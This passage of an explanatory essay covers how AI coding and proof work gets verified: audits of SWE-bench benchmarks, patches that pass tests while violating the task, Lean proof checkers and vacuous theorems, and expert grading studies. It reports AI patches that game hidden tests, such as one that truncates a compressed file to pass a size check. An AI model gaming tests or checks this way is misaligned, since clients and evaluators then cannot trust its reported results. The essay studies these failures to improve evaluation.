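Unfair tests also distort the scores of models that pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software being modified, had added this setting in about version 4.1. Django's code and release notes are public, so they were probably in the model's training data. On such a task, the hidden test measures memory more than programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench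 Pro.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark that should have avoided many of these faults. The benchmark grades patches with the same two sets of tests, but experts rewrote each problem statement and added a list of requirements. For some tasks, they also specified the names and formats that the code must use. People also checked that the tests were relevant. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

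In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of those tasks and withdrew its recommendation, which had lasted five months (Ganhotra 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, which two separate reviews then covered.

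In one review, AI agents explored each task's code, ran tests and examined why models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, so their totals set upper and lower bounds on how often they agreed. If the engineers' 249 included all 200 from the agents' review, the two gave the same verdict on 237 tasks, or 83%. If the lists overlapped as little as possible, they agreed on only 163, or 57%. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate of agreement. When the agents' review assigned a task to a category of fault, the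 engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74% of cases.

OpenAI interprets the lower count as a sign that the agents' review was conservative. That is plausible, because the engineers more often found several faults in one task. They also named tests that covered too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. But this assumes that the engineers were right. The agents could study the surrounding code, where a programmer can often resolve what the task leaves unclear. The engineers formed their first opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, so they may have faulted some tasks that a programmer working in the code could have understood.

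Nobody has an oracle for whether a task is broken, so the auditors faced a version of the problem they were investigating. The reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the automated analysis after forming their first opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record, so the filter was probably better at finding unfair tests than lenient ones.

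*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. It also describes tests that require the original developer's exact class names, and compares passing them to reading the maintainers' minds.

### Loosening a test

The auditors judged whether correct patches would fail, whereas Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for correct patches that had failed. First they asked two AI models from different companies to read each task and its fail-to-pass tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as over-strict only if both models objected. On tasks already known to be over-strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

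One flagged task concerns a Django form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the issue, the form only needs to stop crashing, but the hidden test requires it to return exactly the text "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the form returns whatever the user typed. A patch that does the same for enormous years would fix the crash but fail the test.

The table lists these flags alongside the other counts. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that require more than the task does, while the other reviews also covered different kinds of faults.

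| Benchmark | Reviewers | Tasks reviewed | Judged flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Brand and Denain | 40 that five top submissions all failed | 14 |
| Verified | OpenAI, engineers | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | About 82 |
| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu, two AI models | All 500 | 117 |
| Pro | OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 |
| Pro | OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | 249 |
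| Pro | Aggarwal and Hu, two AI models | All 731 | 258 |

Next, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks. They accepted a loosened version only if the unfixed code still failed it, the developer's fix passed it, and patches that had previously solved the task still passed. They then regraded 2,186 patches from leading agents. These patches had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them now passed.

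A looser test will pass more patches even if the original was fair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from only five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a closely related one, so the loosened tests were passing patches that the original tests had correctly failed.

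So at most 61% of these patches should have passed. If the full 61% should have, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. A company that chose its coding agent based on a small difference on this leaderboard may have chosen the wrong one.

A client who writes hidden tests should hide the inputs but disclose the requirements. For example, the client can keep secret which months the test will check, but if the test needs a sheet called "Cash", the contract should include that name.

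### Wrong patches that pass

Audits of failed tasks find few false acceptances, so finding them requires examining the patches that passed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) did this for three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

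Some wrong patches pass even the full set of tests. SymPy rejected imaginary numbers as coordinates of a point, but when the user turned off automatic evaluation, it rejected ordinary numbers too. An agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked, and the patch passed, but the program also wrongly accepted imaginary coordinates. The developer's fix had corrected the check instead.

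Wang and colleagues found this flaw by differential testing. They had a language model write tests that would pass on the agent's patch and fail on the developer's, or the reverse. Of the passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the developer's fix. Two correct fixes can behave differently, so this alone doesn't make the patches wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect, but couldn't settle most of the others. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

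*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests before any agent submits a patch. It adds tests for code that the existing tests never run, then introduces deliberate bugs into the developer's fix and adds tests that catch them. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions.

In *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent writes new tests after seeing each patch. It lists the task's requirements, looks for one that the patch may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the developer's solution passes it and the patch fails. A second agent then confirms that the task requires the tested behaviour, so that a patch doesn't fail merely for differing from the developer's solution.

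| Benchmark | Passing patches examined | Found to violate the task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |

DeepSWE's result is the most surprising because its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. OpenAI's audit had recommended building new benchmarks this way. However, DeepSWE's tasks are longer, so a patch can miss more requirements, and the three rows don't all cover the same models.

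In one DeepSWE task, the hidden test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another file. A patch by Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two sizes and cut off the end of the compressed file if it wasn't smaller. This passed the test but corrupted the file. Unpacking the file and checking its contents would have revealed the corruption.

These percentages depend on what counts as a requirement. Yao and colleagues also tried a shortcut, reusing a test written for one patch on every other patch for the same task. Their full method confirmed only about half of the shortcut's rejections. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. When a description only implies a requirement, people can reasonably disagree about whether a new test for it fixes an under-covering set of tests or makes the set misaligned.

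### What maintainers would merge

A project might not accept a patch even if it does everything the issue asks. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge agents' work. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

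Maintainers are strict, and their standards differ from one another's and from their predecessors'. To allow for this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accept 17 of an agent's 50 test-passing patches, the raw rate is 34% and the corrected rate is 50%.

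After this correction, about half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. Across all tasks, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without the correction, the difference was 35 points.

The correction assumes that a good patch by an agent is as likely to get a harsh review as a good patch by a person. It also rests on only 47 patches. Given sampling error, the true acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the 50% in the example between about 42% and 63%. "About half" is therefore a fair but rough summary.

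METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer whose patch needs changes can read the comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. These are false acceptances by any standard, and better tests could catch many of them. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't designed to judge style, so passing these patches wasn't a testing error. A client who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about style, but maintainers do, because they will have to read and change the code for years.

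The reasons for failure varied between models. Maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were only due to code quality, while the older model had failed the tests more often. The results were similar when METR also counted patches that the maintainer thought were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so small complaints about style can't account for the whole difference.

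METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the hidden tests. They found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with the audits, which found unfair tests in a large share of hard tasks. The sample was small and not chosen at random, so it may have contained few of the unfair tests. The standards also differed, since the auditors asked whether a patch did what the issue requested and the maintainers asked whether they wanted it in their project. The scikit-learn developers, for example, wanted that two-sentence warning, even though no agent could have known this from the issue.

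## Proof checkers and the statements they check

A hidden test runs a patch on a few chosen inputs, so a wrong patch can pass if it handles those correctly. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and programs such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle can check the proof. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct. Mathematicians later began using it, and AI companies now use it to check proofs that are too long for anyone to read.

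### How Lean reaches a verdict

The worker gives Lean a statement written in Lean's formal language and a proof of it. People and AI models usually write the proof as a series of commands, such as one that splits the problem into cases. Lean expands the commands into a chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. For example, if the proof has already established *A* and "*A* implies *B*", the next step may conclude *B*. If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof. A worker can skip a step by writing "sorry", but Lean then reports that the proof is incomplete.

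The kernel checks only the steps, so it makes no difference who wrote them. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents spent eleven days putting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one line that states the theorem. A client doesn't have to read the agents' 13-million-line proof, but does have to read that one line. It should state that if *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number greater than 2, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup>. Without the word "positive" the statement would be false, because 0<sup>*n*</sup> + 1<sup>*n*</sup> = 1<sup>*n*</sup>.

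In Barr and colleagues' terms, Lean is very nearly sound, since it almost never passes a wrong proof. It is far from complete, because it rejects correct arguments that omit steps a mathematician would find obvious. Filling in those steps makes a proof much longer. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. A reader of Computational Complexity reported factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers. Writing proofs this long used to take too much work for most purposes, but agents now write the extra lines.

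### What the client still has to trust or read

| What the verdict depends on | What can go wrong | What the client can do |
|---|---|---|
| The checking program | A bug lets a false proof through | Run the proof through a second, separately written kernel |
| The axioms, which a proof uses without proving them | An extra axiom assumes the hard part | Have Lean list the axioms |
| The definitions | A familiar word has an unfamiliar meaning | Read every definition the statement relies on |
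| The statement | It differs from what the client wanted | Compare it with the request and try known cases |

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits found a bug that let it write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a mismatch in Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The "proof" used both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

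The trick needed a command that lets a proof rely on compiled code, so the kernel wasn't at fault. Lean records each use of that command as an extra axiom. Anyone who had Lean list the axioms behind the short proof would have seen one that isn't among Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

Cook, in *Automation and Validation*, thinks a client is far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to have the checker accept a faulty proof, because a faulty proof would have to exploit an unknown bug in exactly the right way. This is more reassuring about honest mistakes than about an agent that tries everything until something passes, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 when it found its bug. Checking the proof with a second kernel seems worthwhile when a lot depends on the result.

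### A balance that can't go below zero

Suppose the client of the Excel model asks an agent to prove that the company never overdraws its account. The agent gives Lean this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (cash costs : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ cash - costs := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts a proof that, for any amounts of cash and costs, the balance left after paying the costs is at least zero. But a company with $200,000 in the bank and $350,000 in bills would be overdrawn by $150,000 after paying them.

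The problem is the symbol ℕ, which stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. These include no negative numbers, so Lean defines subtraction to give 0 whenever the answer would otherwise be negative. For example, 200,000 − 350,000 = 0. The theorem is therefore true, and its proof only cites the fact that no natural number is below zero. If the client replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, subtraction can give negative answers. The statement is then false, and Lean will reject any attempted proof.

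An impossible assumption is even worse. If the client wants a theorem about loss-making months, the agent might write the assumption "profit < 0" but again make profit a natural number. Natural numbers are never negative, so no month can satisfy that assumption, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such months, such as that the company doubles its staff's pay in every one.

A client can catch both mistakes without understanding the proofs, much as Chen caught faulty oracles with deliberately bad submissions. The $350,000 case exposes the first mistake. To catch the second, the client can ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, or ask the agent to prove something absurd from them. These checks won't reveal a requirement that the client forgot to state.

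### Proofs of opposite claims

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Yet Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists *p_ne_np*, described as a machine-verified proof that P and NP differ. Arthanari announced the opposite result in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (2026), so at most one of the two claims can be right.

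Lean can accept both proofs without contradicting itself. The description of the first proof mentions two axioms, and if an axiom assumes the hard part of an argument, Lean can check only the rest. For either proof, "machine-verified" means little until the reader knows what the formal statement assumes and how it defines its terms.

A list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't show assumptions that enter through definitions. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on a Lean forum, Washburn (2025) asked for feedback on a proof, built on his own framework, of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, a famous question about the equations behind particle physics. He described the proof as free of axioms and of "sorry", but mathematicians still regard the mass gap as open. The final theorem asserts that something exists with the property `is_pure_su3_ym`. That name is only a label, so what the theorem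 proves depends on how the property is defined.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems. It proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the equations that describe moving fluids. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose along with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they don't match. At one step, OpenAI's paper needs four extra derivatives of a function to control the result, while the closest Lean theorems need five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

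A much smaller example shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim now has a valid proof, but the user's original argument is still wrong.

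None of this casts doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound can't rely on the corresponding Lean theorem, because it doesn't establish that bound.

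Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will stop. Their claim covers all possible texts, so it doesn't estimate how often translations of real papers go wrong. The original prose can also be wrong. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer working without a proof checker found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Such a mistake doesn't necessarily make the theorem false, but it carries over into any work that relies on the faulty step.

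### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to predict very accurately how particles behave. Mathematicians wanted proof that the theory is well defined without simplifying approximations, which is the "existence" half of the problem in Washburn's post. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the models wrote a prose proof on September 9, 2026, and finished the Lean version on October 16. OpenAI then asked five physicists, led by David Gross, to assess it.

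The computer check, which covered about a million lines of Lean, showed that the conclusion follows from the definitions. For Fermat's theorem, such a check would nearly settle whether the theorem is proved, because the statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A statement that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists also needs definitions of a quantum field theory, the role of the Yang–Mills equations in it, and what it means for such a theory to exist.

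*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) had already tackled this for a much simpler theory, in which particles don't interact. Michael Douglas later joined the committee. The paper constructs the theory in Lean and proves that it satisfies a list of conditions that physicists call the Glimm–Jaffe axioms. These conditions have to be proved, unlike Lean's axioms, which a proof may assume. A formal statement that left one out would be easier to prove but would establish less.

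The committee therefore had to judge whether the Lean statement matched the problem. It declared itself satisfied on November 10, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The members wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. With only the prose proof, they would have had to understand it fully before vouching for the theorem.

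Another post on the same blog, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, disputes the statement that was proved but not the Lean check. The official problem description, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, excludes "weak-existence" as a solution unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit. Roughly, a weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit but shows little about that limit. The post argues that this is exactly what OpenAI proved. But Jaffe sat on the committee that accepted the result, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", which is good reason to accept the committee's judgment. Running Lean again couldn't have settled the dispute, because it is about what the problem was meant to require.

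A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, criticizes the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material for mainly checking that the Lean agrees with the prose claims, but that check was the part of the job that still needed people.

### Two kinds of proof for one refutation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

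In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is about

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>.

The *O* hides a constant factor, but the exponent divided by *n* still shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So for any positive *c*, the algorithm is faster than 2<sup>*cn*</sup> once *n* is large enough.

ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 16 and that the Lean check finished the next day. Computational Complexity points out that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. The weaker bound is still enough for the refutation, but anyone citing the paper's exact bound has to rely on its written proof.

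In Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider reminded readers that people must check whether the Lean statement matches the paper's claim. This includes checking how the statement counts steps, because a fast running time would mean nothing if a definition let the algorithm do unlimited work in a single step.

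Within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs, aiming for simplicity rather than the best bound. Computational Complexity recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. The Lean proof gave researchers grounds to stop relying on the hypothesis, and the simpler proofs let them see why it fails and what else the method might do. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the thinking behind a human solution is often more valuable than the solution. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams set up a site to discuss the refutation and said their involvement shouldn't count as certification.

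### When the proof is only in prose

If a proof has no formal version, expert readers have to check the argument as well as the statement. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how well AI systems answer real research questions. That February, they published ten questions that had come up in their own work and kept the answers encrypted. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) tested several systems on ten more problems and published referees' reports on the answers.

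Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof* describes the plan for grading the proofs. Experts would meet for two days and give each proof a journal-style verdict of acceptance without changes, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The citations also had to be right. Castelvecchi reports in *Nature* that the best of four systems scored 6 out of 10, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* puts it at six or seven "basically right". Lean has no verdict between acceptance and rejection. A referee can pass a proof with a small gap that is easy to repair, but another referee may disagree about how small the gap is.

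AI has improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but the organisers' experience of checking is still relevant. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The organisers had human solutions to all ten problems, but a known solution is of limited help when the AI takes a different route. If the answers had come with Lean proofs, the referees could have concentrated on the ten statements and their definitions. But somebody would first have had to write those definitions, which can be a project in itself in a new area of research.

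### Programs that come with proofs

A client can use Lean for software too. The statement to prove is then that the program meets its specification.

A client who wants a program that sorts a list of numbers might require the output to be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the client must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Those two conditions are enough, even if the program uses hundreds of lines of clever code to sort quickly.

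Wentworth objects that writing the specification takes as much work as writing the code, or more. This is convincing for most software, such as an app to track a septic business's customers, where the requirements are mostly a long list of the owner's preferences. Writing them formally would amount to designing the app.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the Python testing tool Hypothesis, adds that a specification can be wrong about the world. The speaker separates the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and finds a substantial gap between each and the next. A proof closes only the gap between the specification and the program. The talk criticises a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their output is safe for humans. Nobody knows enough biology to write down what "safe" means there. Cook found a more ordinary case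 when he looked into collision avoidance software for Amazon's drone programme. The software was proven to work if two objects flew at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude, which real aircraft don't do.

Even so, engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems, as Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes. Well-known examples are CompCert, a C compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system. In such cases the specification is worth writing because it changes slowly and many people depend on it. A compiler's main requirement is that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes, and one proof of that covers every program anyone compiles. Carlini's comparison of Claude's compiler with GCC covered only the programs he tried. A proof would have required formal descriptions of C and of three processor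 families, which other compiler projects could then reuse.

Writing the proofs used to be the other large part of the work. Galois found that Claude Code, soon after its release, could complete many complex proof steps independently but still needed a person to act as project manager. The agents that formalised Fermat's theorem in 2026 worked largely on their own. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also an agent's algorithm with a machine-checked proof, although, according to a prediction in Computational Complexity, no version of it will ever beat existing solvers. These examples suggest that proving a program correct is quickly becoming easier, at least when the specification is clear.

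Agents can draft the specification too, but then the client has to understand it. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity warned that people who don't know Lean don't know what they have formalised. Contradictory definitions in Lean make every theorem worthless, whereas a mistake in a Python program may cause only a bug that its users can live with. For the Excel model, an agent could prove that the cash sheet never counts a signed contract as money in the bank, provided the client thinks to ask for that proof.

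## Hiring experts to grade the work

No proof can show that a growth rate of 40% is sensible. The Excel model's client can pay an accountant to judge the rate, but then has to decide how much to trust the accountant. Researchers who test AI models on professional work have the same problem on a larger scale, and have published how they recruit graders and how often the graders agree.

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI compared AI models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including accountants, nurses and lawyers. Each task consists of a request, usually with files, and the product a professional delivered in response. OpenAI published 220 of these tasks, which each take a professional about 9.5 hours on average.

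### From recruitment to verdict

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and complete training. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. It then brought in other experts from the same occupations to grade the work. A client hiring one accountant can cheaply run a similar test by asking each candidate to review a workbook with errors the client already knows about.

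A grader saw the request, the files and two or more deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and explained the ranking in detail. The deliverables were unlabelled because a grader who expects AI work to be poor may look harder for its faults. This only partly hid their origin, because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

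Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model required 1,980 comparisons, roughly a year's full-time work for one expert.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much of the time saved by a model is lost again in review. Suppose an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the job if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

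*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs to do the job, and *w* the share of results that are good enough. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts if nobody checked its work, but only 1.12 times faster with review and repairs. With the older GPT-4o, which matched this standard on one task in eight, the expert would have finished sooner without the model.

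Both models are out of date, and results from current ones need fewer repairs. But a better model reduces only the last term of the formula. Even if every result were good enough, the expert would still spend *R* finding that out. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always recognises a good result, and it leaves out the damage from a disastrous one that passes review.

### What a win rate can show

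Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original comparison. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as or better than the professional's. An employer can learn from this how people in the same occupation rate the model's work against an experienced professional's, but not how much of the work was correct. If the professional's forecast leaves out two costs and the model's leaves out one, graders may prefer the model's forecast even though it shouldn't be used.

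A loss is just as ambiguous. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate the tasks GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Nearly half called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. Because the experts re-rated only losses, they could change verdicts only in the model's favour. Re-rating the wins would presumably have overturned some of those too.

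Win rates also combine qualities that a client may value differently. Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A long prompt with instructions to check files before submitting them, mostly for layout problems, raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A client who only needs the June cash balance may not care about that improvement.

Agreement between graders averaged 71%, counting two matching verdicts as 1, opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as one half. Two graders who picked "model", "human" or "tie" at random would score 56%. Disagreements of this size partly cancel out over hundreds of verdicts, so a win rate can be fairly stable even though the individual verdicts are unreliable. A taste that most graders share, such as a liking for neat slides, doesn't cancel out. The client with one spreadsheet has to act on a single verdict, without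 any averaging.

### Would a reasonable client accept it?

Graders in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, which is closer to the question a client would ask. The phrase "reasonable client" is meant to keep out graders' personal taste. The index consists of 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and data analysis, each with the original brief and the work a freelancer delivered.

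Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. So graders now compare the whole deliverable with the freelancer's and write down their reasons. They are trained to excuse small flaws that the freelancer's version shares, to stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and to watch for common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. The grading isn't blind, because graders always know which version is the freelancer's.

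Three graders vote on each project, and the majority decides. The researchers revised the instructions until graders agreed at least 85% of the time on a sample, and the final version reached 94.4%.

Graders took 11.4 minutes on average to judge projects that had taken freelancers about 29 hours. They could be this quick because so much of the AI's work was obviously bad. One typical fault was a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A grader can reject a project after finding one such fault but has to look at everything before accepting it, so Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as AI improves.

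The researchers also checked the graders' decisions. They re-examined every acceptance, and two of the researchers regraded 50 randomly chosen comparisons. They found no wrong rejections in that sample, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Re-examining every acceptance was easy when the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the same audit would now cover about two projects in five.

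The index leaves out work that graders couldn't judge on the spot. It excludes search-engine optimisation because the results take months to appear, and back-end programming because graders couldn't easily inspect it on the researchers' platform. The index's good agreement figures therefore apply to the kinds of work where the oracle problem is mildest.

### Agreement by chance

An agreement rate of 94.4% looks far better than GDPval's 71%, but graders who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

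κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching verdicts. The expected share, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is the share that would match if each grader kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two accountants grade the same 100 workbooks and disagree on 20, with each failing ten that the other passes. If most of the workbooks are sound, they might agree to pass 70 and fail 10. Each accountant then passes 80%. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.68. The table compares this with a more evenly mixed batch.

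| Batch | Both pass | Both fail | Split | *p*<sub>o</sub> | *p*<sub>e</sub> | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound | 70 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Half sound, half faulty | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The accountants agree equally often in both batches, but agreeing on the mostly sound one takes less skill. The effect is extreme when almost everything fails, as it did in the early Remote Labor Index results. There, 94.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.41 if each grader passed 5% of the work, but only 0.04 if each passed 3%. With a pass rate of 41%, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.88. Agreement on a batch of nearly all bad work therefore can't show whether the graders were any good, though the regrading of 50 comparisons suggests they weren't guessing.

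When the index's graders compared two AI deliverables, they chose among three possible answers and agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, which is a kappa of about 0.35. GDPval's 71% gives about the same kappa if random choice scores 56%, although Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual kappa a poor fit for verdicts that include ties. Even people who know the field seem to find it hard to agree on which of two whole pieces of work is better.

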